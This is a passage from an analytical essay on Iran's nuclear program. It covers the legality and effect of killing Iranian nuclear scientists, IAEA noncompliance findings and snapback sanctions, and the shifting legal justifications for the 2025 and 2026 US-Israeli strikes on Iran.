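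Iran's enrichment grew after the first wave, and by late 2013 the country had about twice as many centrifuges as before the killings began. Abbasi, who had survived the bomb on his car, ran the national atomic energy agency from 2011 to 2013, during much of that expansion. The killings did not stop enrichment. But only one of the four men who died, Ahmadi Roshan, worked at Natanz, so the growth in enrichment is weak evidence of whether the killings slowed work on a warhead.

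Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent and threatening to restrict inspections. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021 and went to 60 percent in April, after the sabotage at Natanz. By May 2025 it had about 400 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, enough for ten warheads if enriched further, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The United States had left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran was already exceeding its limits when Fakhrizadeh was killed. The killing strengthened the legislators who wanted to go further, but it was not the main cause of the buildup.

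The effect of the 2025 killings is even harder to isolate, because Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in the same twelve days. In Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026), former Israeli intelligence and security officials said that Iran still had the expertise to rebuild. Killing designers also does not remove uranium, and a stockpile of 441 kilograms was still in question in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). Padovan seems about right to estimate a real setback, measured in years, but one well short of the complete break between generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. She adds that Iran can look to Russia for help and now has a stronger motive to build a weapon.

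### The law in peacetime and in war

The law is fairly clear in peacetime. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Iran, Israel and the United States have all joined, forbids the arbitrary taking of life. A state's agents may kill only when nothing less will stop an immediate threat to someone's life, and a physicist driving to work poses no such threat. Michael Gross, a political theorist, argues in *Assassination and Targeted Killing* (2006) that killing a named person without due process is murder. Israel and the United States dispute that the covenant binds them outside their own territory, but an assassination in Tehran violates Iran's sovereignty whether or not it does. To defend the killings of 2010–2012, a lawyer would have to show that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict.

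In an armed conflict, soldiers and scientists who belong to the armed forces are lawful targets at any time, even when asleep. Civilians lose their protection only while they "take a direct part in hostilities". In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross set out three requirements for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or people the law protects, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side against the other. Michael Schmitt, who wrote the Lieber Institute article and was one of the experts the Red Cross consulted, thinks that knowingly building a nuclear weapon for a country at war meets the first and third requirements.

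Lawyers disagree about whether a nuclear scientist's work causes harm directly enough for the scientist to lose civilian protection. The Red Cross holds that the harm must follow in a single causal step, and that weapons research and design usually do not meet this standard. On this view a bomb designer has the same protection as a worker in a munitions factory. But a footnote in its guidance records that some of the experts doubted this for extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, had argued in 1990 that people doing such critical work were "civilians in name and garb only." Schmitt would instead consider how indispensable a person's work is to the use of force against the enemy. Writing five days after the first killings of June 2025, without access to Israel's intelligence, he leaned toward thinking the killings lawful and expected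 many colleagues to disagree.

The Red Cross rule is easier to apply and protects more people. Schmitt's test can cover the rare designer who matters more than a battalion, but the result depends on the bottleneck theory, and the attacker has a strong incentive to exaggerate how indispensable the victim was. The causal chain was also long in June 2025, because Iran still had to enrich its uranium further, assemble a weapon and decide to use it. Schmitt replies that merely having a bomb would affect how an enemy fights.

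Even when a scientist is a lawful target, the expected harm to bystanders must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. On 24 June 2025 an Israeli strike on a house in northern Iran killed Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who led explosives research at SPND. According to a report preserved by Airwars, the local deputy governor said the strike killed nine people, injured 33 and destroyed four homes. Whether the strike was proportionate depends on how much his death set back the program.

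### From the weapon to the person who builds it

One argument for the killings is that the scientists are criminals. On this view, Iran promised never to build a nuclear weapon, so building one is a crime, and a state may attack criminals it cannot arrest. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments, and designing a warhead is not a crime under international law. Even if it were, the scientists should be put on trial. As Gabriella Blum and Philip Heymann explain in *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing* (2010), armies kill enemy soldiers for being dangerous, whether or not the soldiers are guilty of anything.

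The argument is stronger if it starts from the danger the scientists posed. Many philosophers accept that people who knowingly help create an unjust threat to others' lives lose some of their protection, if killing them is necessary to avert the threat. Garren, who condemns the killings of 2010–2012, grants that Robert Oppenheimer and some of his colleagues on the Manhattan Project took a direct part in hostilities.

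He denies that the Iranians were doing anything comparable, because nobody knew whether they were building a bomb. The stolen archive has since weakened that claim for Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari, who both attended the weapons meetings of 2003, but it does not show what they were doing in 2010. Some of the scientists may also not have been free to refuse. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, point out that Iran's government has intimidated and imprisoned nuclear scientists. Schmitt thinks a coerced scientist is still a lawful target, but such a person is surely less responsible for the threat.

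Garren also argues that the threat was too remote. The political theorist Michael Walzer allows force short of war, such as a blockade, against a brutal regime with a record of aggression, even when no attack is imminent. Garren replies that a state may use lesser force only where war itself would be justified. This reply is too broad, since by his own account it rules out sanctions as well as assassinations. His better reply is that Walzer's condition would not restrain any government, because any government can call an enemy brutal and aggressive. Iran could have said the same of the United States after the invasion of Iraq. It is also hard to call killing scientists necessary to prevent a nuclear attack if it delays the program and perhaps makes Iran more determined to pursue it.

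If helping to build nuclear weapons is enough to make someone a legitimate target, then so are the staff of Los Alamos in the United States and Dimona in Israel. The governments that defend the Iranian killings do not accept this. They could point out that American warheads break no treaty, though legal warheads are just as dangerous. A better reply is that the weapon's purpose matters, because a designer who maintains a deterrent helps to prevent a war, while one who arms an aggressive government helps to start one. Killing American designers would also leave thousands of finished warheads in place and might provoke their use.

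That reply is coherent, but it makes a scientist's right to life depend on someone else's judgment of their government. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* quotes Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the Iranians worked for a "rogue regime" that wanted Israel eliminated, and so were "legitimate targets". He also said that German and Japanese leaders would not have hesitated to kill the Manhattan Project's scientists. In the first remark, he extends the outlaw label from the state to its employees. The label has not been applied consistently either, since North Korea's scientists also arm a government that threatens its neighbors, and there is no known campaign to kill them.

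The law of armed conflict makes no such distinction between governments. If Schmitt's test permits Israel to kill Iranian designers during a war, it also permits Iran to kill Israeli designers whose work is equally critical. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, which defends the bottleneck theory, concedes that hostile states will eventually cite these killings to justify attacks on American and Israeli scientists, and counts this as a future downside of the operation.

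## Findings of noncompliance and Security Council resolutions

On 12 June 2025, hours before Israel began killing Iran's nuclear scientists, the IAEA's Board of Governors formally found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Such a finding is the closest thing in international law to a verdict that a state has cheated on its nuclear promises. Iran's government said the vote had prepared the ground for the attack. If that is right, an inspection agency with no power to authorize force can still make a state look like a legitimate target.

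### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure for handling noncompliance. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, a body of 35 member governments. The Board calls on the state to remedy any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred". The Board must also report the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

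*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) shows from the agency's records that reporting is less automatic in practice. Inspectors first try to resolve a discrepancy with the state. If they fail, the Director General may call in the state's ambassador or visit its capital before sending the Board a written report. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in these reports, so the Board decides whether the term applies, and its members vote as government representatives rather than judges.

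The IAEA Board of Governors has never agreed on what "noncompliance" means. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that it should cover only a material breach, one serious enough to concern the Security Council. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act if inspectors cannot confirm that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, so it does not have to prove diversion. The negotiators wanted this rule because they thought inspectors would probably never be able to provide such proof. The rule also lets the Board report a state that has merely failed to clear up a suspicion, although Carlson thinks the Board needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not.

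A finding of noncompliance has modest legal effects. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of equipment and suspend the state's privileges as a member. The IAEA Statute does not mention force. The Security Council may ignore the Board's report, issue a statement or pass a resolution. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose binding sanctions, but it would have to authorize military action separately. Any of the five permanent members can veto either step.

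The Board must report a finding of noncompliance, but the Statute sets no deadline (Goldschmidt 2009, *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*). A Board that wants to spare a state can therefore delay the report or make no finding at all.

The noncompliance procedure barely applies to some states, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan. The last three accept inspection only at particular plants. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that his inspectors could no longer rule out diversion of fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. He stressed that he was not reporting a breach. Both governments accepted extra measures, and by June 1982 inspectors could do their work again.

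### Six cases compared

By Carlson's count, the IAEA had reported six states to the Security Council for noncompliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The table compares four of them with South Korea and Egypt, which the Board discussed but did not find in noncompliance. Most of the details come from Findlay and Goldschmidt.

| State | What it had not declared | What the Board did | What the Security Council did |
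|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Separation of 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Noted noncompliance by the former regime and reported it "for information purposes" | Took no action |
| North Korea, 1993 | Some of its plutonium separation, and two suspected waste sites it would not open | Finding by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions; reported at once | Called on it to comply; no sanctions until 2006 |
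| Libya, 2004 | An enrichment program and nuclear weapon designs | Finding, reported "for information purposes only" | Welcomed Libya's cooperation |
| South Korea, 2004 | Uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and production of uranium metal | No finding; chair's statement of "serious concern" | Received no report |
| Egypt, 2005 | Imported uranium and fuel rods, and irradiation experiments that continued until 2003 | No finding; chair's summary | Received no report |
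| Iran, 2005–2006 | Centrifuge tests, uranium conversion, laser enrichment and plutonium separation | Finding by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions; reported after a second vote of 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions | Demanded that it stop enriching, then imposed sanctions |

Romania had separated only a trivial amount of plutonium, and its new government had asked for the inspection itself. Mohamed ElBaradei, later the Director General, thought the government wanted to discredit the fallen communist regime. The Board still called the breach noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council, so a small quantity did not rule out a finding. Libya had obtained bomb designs, but the Board praised its cooperation and asked nothing of the Security Council. By March 2004 the Board could therefore make a lenient finding against a state that confessed, but it did not do so for South Korea eight months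 later, or for Egypt.

Apart from Romania, every state on Carlson's list had been on American lists of rogue states or sponsors of terrorism. This pattern could reflect favoritism toward friends of the United States, but it would also appear if the Board had acted on the worst cases, since Iraq, North Korea and Libya had been working on weapons and Syria had hidden a reactor. Comparing South Korea with Iran is a better test of favoritism because some of their offenses were the same.

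### What South Korea and Iran had hidden

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal. The average enrichment was about 10 percent, and the highest was 77 percent. Inspectors then learned that South Korea had made about 154 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal in the 1980s. In 1982 its scientists had also tried to separate plutonium from irradiated fuel that contained about 0.7 grams of it. A bomb needs around seven to ten kilograms of plutonium, according to Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium*, so the fuel held at most a ten-thousandth of the plutonium needed for one.

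South Korea only partly deserved the credit it later got for coming forward. It disclosed the laser experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Before that, it had twice refused to let inspectors visit the laser center. When it let them in, in March 2004, it would not let them take samples and said the laser program used no nuclear material. The IAEA had found traces of plutonium at the Seoul reactor in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but South Korea did not admit the separation experiment until 2004. It had reported the dissolved fuel to the agency as unirradiated waste.

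South Korea cooperated fully after August 2004. The government said it had known nothing about the experiments and that only the institute's president had authorized the laser work. Inspectors could not easily check this account. The Arms Control Association notes that the country had run a nuclear weapons program in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure.

Iran's secret nuclear work began to come out in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group described hidden sites at Natanz and Arak. According to Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, Iran used 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges. It also used about 800 kilograms of other uranium compounds and 30 kilograms of uranium metal in undeclared experiments. *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) argues that South Korea had admitted to every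 kind of violation found in Iran up to 2003, and that the 8 kilograms of uranium in Iran's laser experiments was not vastly more than South Korea's 3.5.

The comparison with South Korea is fair for the lasers, but Iran was also building a plant for tens of thousands of centrifuges, with technology from A. Q. Khan's network, and South Korea had nothing like it. Iran's cooperation was also uneven. From late 2003, Iran let inspectors use the wider powers of the Additional Protocol, but it left advanced centrifuge research out of its declarations and razed a site at Lavisan where the IAEA suspected weapons work.

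### Gravity or alignment

Carlson attributes the failures of South Korea and Egypt to poor training, weak regulators and misunderstanding. Goldschmidt also sees no sign of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment in either country. The chair of the IAEA Board said the quantities of nuclear material "have not been significant" and welcomed South Korea's corrective steps (IAEA, 2004).

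Goldschmidt nevertheless thinks South Korea was clearly in noncompliance and calls the Board's decision an "unfortunate precedent". He says political considerations dominated the decision, partly because South Korea was then in the six-party talks on North Korea's weapons and a report to the Security Council would have been embarrassing. Seoul lobbied hard against such a report, and Findlay writes that some American officials did not want a key ally treated like Iran.

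Washington's interests conflicted, however. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* cites diplomats who said the United States wanted the Security Council to take up South Korea's case as a precedent for Iran. John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, suggested reporting it, but by November the American ambassador was telling the Board that the violation was not worth reporting.

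The Board also made no finding of noncompliance against Iran that month. Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, and in return they would not support sending its case to the Security Council. The Board made its finding only in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium. Resuming conversion broke a voluntary promise, not the safeguards agreement, and the Board had known about the breaches it cited since November 2003. Those breaches made a finding possible earlier, but governments sought one when negotiations failed.

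The gravity of Iran's conduct explains well why Iran was sanctioned and South Korea was not. It does not explain why the Board made no finding of noncompliance against South Korea, when it could have reported the case for information only. Diplomatic convenience and South Korea's ties with friendly governments better explain the lack of a finding.

### A special rule for Iran

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. That July, the Council demanded in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing within a month. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1737. It acted under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures "not involving the use of armed force". When the Council tightened the sanctions in 2010, it added that nothing in the new resolution compelled states to use or threaten force.

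These resolutions took away Iran's right to enrich uranium, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid. Other states, such as Japan and Brazil, could go on enriching under inspection. The Council had the legal power to impose this restriction on Iran, and it was meant to be temporary. The July 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran limited enrichment. The Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 and lifted the earlier sanctions. That December the IAEA gave its "final assessment" of Iran's suspected past weapons work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

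### The finding of June 2025

From 2019, the year after the United States left the agreement, inspectors were asking about nuclear material and activities at places Iran had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, summed up the inquiry for the Board in a report at the end of May 2025. Britain, France, Germany and the United States based their case for a finding on it. Their statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), gives its main points:

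- Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had belonged to a secret nuclear program until the early 2000s.
- Until 2018 it had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad. The IAEA does not know where these things went.
- It had cleaned up sites and demolished buildings while inspectors were asking it to preserve them.

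Grossi concluded that he could not rule out undeclared nuclear material in Iran or give assurance that the program was exclusively peaceful.

On 12 June, nineteen members of the Board voted for the finding. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. The Board delayed its report to the Security Council. The four sponsors called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran, the phrase the Council had used about Iraq in 2002. The sponsors denied that the resolution was an escalation and said it would strengthen diplomacy.

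Iran's formal breach was its failure to explain old sites and missing material. Governments worried much more about its uranium enriched to 60 percent, but that was not part of the breach, because Iran had declared it and inspectors were still measuring it. The sponsors mentioned that stockpile as a further concern.

### The return of UN sanctions

Resolution 2231 contained an unusual clause known as snapback. Any state still in the 2015 agreement could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to carry it out. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so Russia and China, which usually protect Iran, could not use their vetoes to prevent the sanctions from returning.

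Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. In November the British ambassador to the IAEA told its Board, on behalf of the four Western powers, that the Council had reimposed six resolutions (Kitsell 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*).

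Russia, China and Iran call this invalid, arguing that the Europeans had not kept their own side of the agreement and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans reply that they opened that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's enrichment was far over the limit. The wording of Resolution 2231 favors the Europeans, since it required only that a participant believe the failure to be significant. The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is more serious, but no court has ruled on it. If the old resolutions are back in force, Iran is again forbidden to enrich uranium at all. The Board's majority assumes that they are. In June 2026, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), it reminded Iran of its duty under Resolution 1737 to suspend enrichment.

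### Certificates of outlaw status

Governments have read more into these decisions than they state. The Board said in June 2025 that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. On the same day, Israel's foreign ministry said Iran was running a secret nuclear weapons program. British and American officials had drawn a similarly unsupported conclusion about Iraq's missing weapons.

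The IAEA rejected this reading after the bombing had begun. Grossi told CNN on 17 June that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". He also said military action was a political decision that had nothing to do with the agency's report. He described the report accurately, but too late to affect how governments used the vote. Still, the Board could hardly have hidden real breaches because someone might misuse the finding.

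The IAEA Board's June 2025 vote finding Iran in noncompliance did not cause Israel's attack, since Israel had chosen which scientists to kill by November 2024, seven months earlier. A finding has been neither necessary nor sufficient for a strike. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor when the IAEA was satisfied with Iraq's compliance, and destroyed Syria's reactor almost four years before the Board found Syria in noncompliance. North Korea has been in noncompliance since 1993, and no state has bombed it. A finding also concerns a state's conduct rather than its character, so the state can correct the problem. The Board closed Libya's case in 2008, after Libya had opened its sites.

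The claim is more convincing if limited to how a finding helps a strike's supporters. Three of the four sponsors of the 2025 resolution, the United States, France and Germany, later supported Israel's claim of self-defense, explicitly or implicitly. They might well have done so without the vote, but the finding let governments present Iran as a proven violator when nobody had shown that an Iranian attack was imminent.

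The bombing led to a new complaint against Iran, which has kept inspectors away from the damaged sites ever since. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to deplore this as a continued failure by Iran to remedy its noncompliance. In September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action.

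Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied any noncompliance and blamed the attacks for the situation the Board was complaining about, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). His response does not answer the 2025 finding, which concerned questions Iran had failed to answer for six years before the bombing. The attacks were a stronger excuse for keeping inspectors out in the first months than later. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the four Western powers were citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained. But war had broken out again in February, and Iran had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets.

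Baghaei had a better point about the Board's resolution of June 2026, which lists Iran's failures over the previous year in detail but does not mention the bombing of the sites. The Security Council had condemned the Osirak raid, and the IAEA had at least expressed regret over the one in Syria.

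## The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found the country in noncompliance, and the United States joined nine days later. Both governments said they were preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. In February 2026 they attacked again, killed Iran's supreme leader and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. By December 2026 the Islamic Republic was still in power, and inspectors had not seen its near-weapons-grade uranium for almost eighteen months.

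### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel's first strikes hit more than 100 sites, including nuclear plants, missile factories and command posts, according to the Lebanese newspaper L'Orient Today. They also killed nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but air defenses intercepted them and nobody was hurt, according to *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025). A ceasefire followed within two days.

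Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, told the Security Council that Iran was an "existential and imminent" threat and that Israel had used the "last window of opportunity" to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. According to a legal defense of the operation published in the journal *JUSTICE*, Iran was by then very close to being able to assemble such weapons.

The American case was narrower. Dorothy Shea of the U.S. Mission to the United Nations (2025) wrote to the Council on 27 June that the United States had acted in collective self-defense of Israel and "solely against the Iranian nuclear program". She called Iran a "rogue regime" that had violated "the norms of civilized nations", and argued that its record gave no reason to believe its claims of peaceful intent. But she offered Iran a deal if it gave up its nuclear ambitions. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the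 nuclear sites and announced the war's "Official END".

### The war that began in February 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces crushed mass protests, killing more than 7,000 people and perhaps as many as 30,000, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Trump promised the protesters help. In February American and Iranian negotiators met to discuss Iran's nuclear program, and the Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week.

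On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had led the country since 1989. In a video address, published in full in the Associated Press's *Trump urges Iranians to 'take over your government'* (2026), Trump said Iran was still developing its nuclear program and planned missiles that could reach the United States. In a later speech, transcribed by Senate Democrats, he told Iran's soldiers and police to lay down their arms or face "certain death".

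Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states that had not joined the attack. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. By the end of March the war had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region, including at least thirteen American service members. One American missile attack hit a school and killed around 170 people, most of them children.

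The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear program and the lifting of sanctions. Fighting resumed in July after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the deadline of 17 August passed without a deal.

Mediators kept working through the autumn. Vice President JD Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, saw no need to meet yet. In early November the Republicans lost the midterm elections, and Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war." On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to work on crime and corruption at home, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Tehran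 never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reported on 6 December that Araghchi was still willing to negotiate. He wanted Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take steps to build confidence first.

### How the reasons changed

American officials gave several reasons for the second campaign. D'Alessandra sorts them into protecting Iranian civilians, changing the regime and self-defense.

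| Date | Speaker | Stated reason for using force |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Dorothy Shea, acting US ambassador to the UN | Destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and defend Israel |
| January 2026 | Donald Trump | Help protesters whom the government was killing |
| 28 February 2026 | Donald Trump | End the nuclear and missile threat; Iranians should "take over your government" |
| 2 March 2026 | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Destroy missiles that threatened American forces, before Iran could retaliate for an expected Israeli attack |
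| 10 March 2026 | Michael Waltz, US ambassador to the UN | Protect American forces, shipping and allies in a war already under way |
| 21 April 2026 | Reed Rubinstein, State Department legal adviser | Continue that war; destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting nuclear weapons |

The nuclear program remained on the list, but missiles became more prominent. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), Waltz said Iran was building missiles to shield its efforts to reconstitute the nuclear program. That argument made it possible to call the June strikes "crippling" and still claim a serious nuclear threat eight months later.

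Some of the other reasons did not fit the facts well. Trump had said that Iran would "soon" have missiles able to reach the United States, but his director of national intelligence testified in March that Iran "could begin to develop" them before 2035 if it tried. Waltz also cited the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, but Iran closed the strait only after the attack.

### One continuing war

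The April 2026 memorandum rests mainly on the claim that the war never stopped. Writing for the U.S. State Department, Rubinstein argued that a country already fighting in self-defense does not have to justify each new operation separately. In his view, a war ends when fighting has stopped and is unlikely to resume. He considered the June 2025 truce a pause for negotiations, during which all sides kept planning for more fighting.

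Other lawyers date the war much earlier. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a post on Lawfire, a Duke University law blog, collects their arguments. Some date it from the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, and others from the killing of hundreds of American soldiers in Iraq by Iranian-backed militias.

Just Security replied that the administration had itself announced the war's end. In October 2025 the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that Trump had stopped. The more basic objection is that Rubinstein used the wrong body of law. The test for whether an armed conflict exists determines when the Geneva Conventions protect soldiers and civilians, not who had the right to use force. Capturing a single soldier can be enough to meet it. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did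 not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

Rubinstein relied mainly on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan was discussing armed groups and assumed that the first use of force had been lawful, which is the point in dispute here. Iran considers itself the victim of the June 2025 attacks, so by the same reasoning it could have bombed Israel or American bases at any time in the next eight months without a new justification.

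### Imminence and the last window

Other defenders of the war, unlike Rubinstein, relied on imminence. The Lawfire post applies the "last window" standard to the 2026 campaign and points out that Iran was trying to replace the more than 70 air defense systems and radars it had lost in June 2025. According to Rubio, the window would close in a year or a year and a half, when Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

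D'Alessandra found no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack, even by that looser standard. Shortly before the war, Rubio had said that Iran was "not enriching right now". The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation", according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen had counted imminence as an important factor in assessing the 2025 campaign. They thought that campaign's success made the 2026 campaign harder to justify, because it had pushed the nuclear danger further into the future.

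The missing air defenses are a poor argument that an Iranian attack was imminent. Their absence made Iran easier to attack in early 2026 than it might be later, but it isn't evidence of when Iran would attack. Even on Rubio's estimate, there was time for the technical talks planned for the following week.

### Defending Israel and protecting Iranians

Collective self-defense allows any country to help another that is under armed attack and asks for help. Defenders of the strikes cite Iran's missile barrages against Israel in April and October 2024 and the attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, which Iran arms. Just Security answers that both barrages followed Israeli attacks, the first on an Iranian government building in Damascus. Under the International Court of Justice's rulings, arming a group does not by itself make its attacks the supplier's own, although the United States has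 never accepted the court's narrow definition of an armed attack. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the truce of June 2025 and the new campaign. The collective self-defense argument therefore depends on the claim that the fighting was one continuing war.

On 2 March, Rubio argued that Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against Americans, so the United States had to strike first. The lawyer Eliav Lieblich replied that a government cannot claim self-defense against retaliation for an attack it is helping to carry out, and that a government with influence over the first attacker must try to stop the attack. Rubio later withdrew his claim.

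The Lawfire post adds the January massacre as a separate justification, comparing it to the killings that led NATO to bomb Serbia over Kosovo in 1999. Most governments and lawyers hold that only the Security Council can authorize military intervention to stop such killings. D'Alessandra also doubts that the United States attacked for that purpose, because the killing had peaked a month earlier and American officials had since turned to nuclear demands. The massacre is better evidence of the Iranian government's character than of why the United States attacked when it did.

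### Reactions abroad, compared with 1981 and 2007

After the June 2025 strikes, Iran asked the United Nations to condemn Israel and the United States. It cited Resolution 487, in which the Security Council had condemned the Osirak raid, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). The precedent fit well, since Iran's enrichment plants, like Osirak, had been under safeguards. But the United States, which had voted to condemn Israel in 1981, had now joined the attack and could veto any resolution. Several Western governments also accepted Israel's claim of self-defense.

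Western governments gave the 2026 campaign less support. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States, and European leaders refused Trump's request to help reopen the strait. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the attack violated the UN Charter, and more than 100 international lawyers signed a letter saying the same. China accused Washington of attacking during negotiations, according to Reuters' *Russia and China accuse US of exaggerating Iran nuclear threat* (2026). Russian President Vladimir Putin called the operation a "cynical violation" of international law, though his own invasion of Ukraine weakened his credibility as a defender of the Charter.

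The Security Council condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states but not the attack that had provoked them. The Council had grounds to condemn Iran, since several of those states had stayed out of the war. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria had also escaped condemnation, but Israel had kept that raid secret and Syria had hidden the reactor. In 2026 the attackers acted openly, and the American veto protected them.

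Iran's reputation was no better in June 2025 than in February 2026, but more Western governments supported the first campaign. In June they could cite a recent IAEA finding and Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, and the declared targets were mostly military and nuclear. By February the nuclear threat had receded, and the attackers killed a head of state. The outlaw label seems to have added little to a weak case among governments that did not use it themselves.

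### Damage to the nuclear program

Murphy reports that the June strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program differed from the start. A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said several key sites would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon's spokesman later estimated the delay at one to two years.

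These estimates mostly concerned buildings and machines, but the uranium is the larger uncertainty. The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten bombs. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location. Some of it may be buried or damaged. On 2 April 2026, Trump said he did not care about the uranium because it was underground.

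By the standard formula for enrichment, raising uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes only 1 or 2 percent of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90 percent. Fewer than 200 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could in theory make enough for one bomb in about a month. Iran would still need to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, and the bombing and the killing of scientists probably did more damage to those steps. The loss of the big enrichment plants limits Iran's ability to make more enriched uranium more than its ability to use what it already has.

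### What inspectors can no longer see

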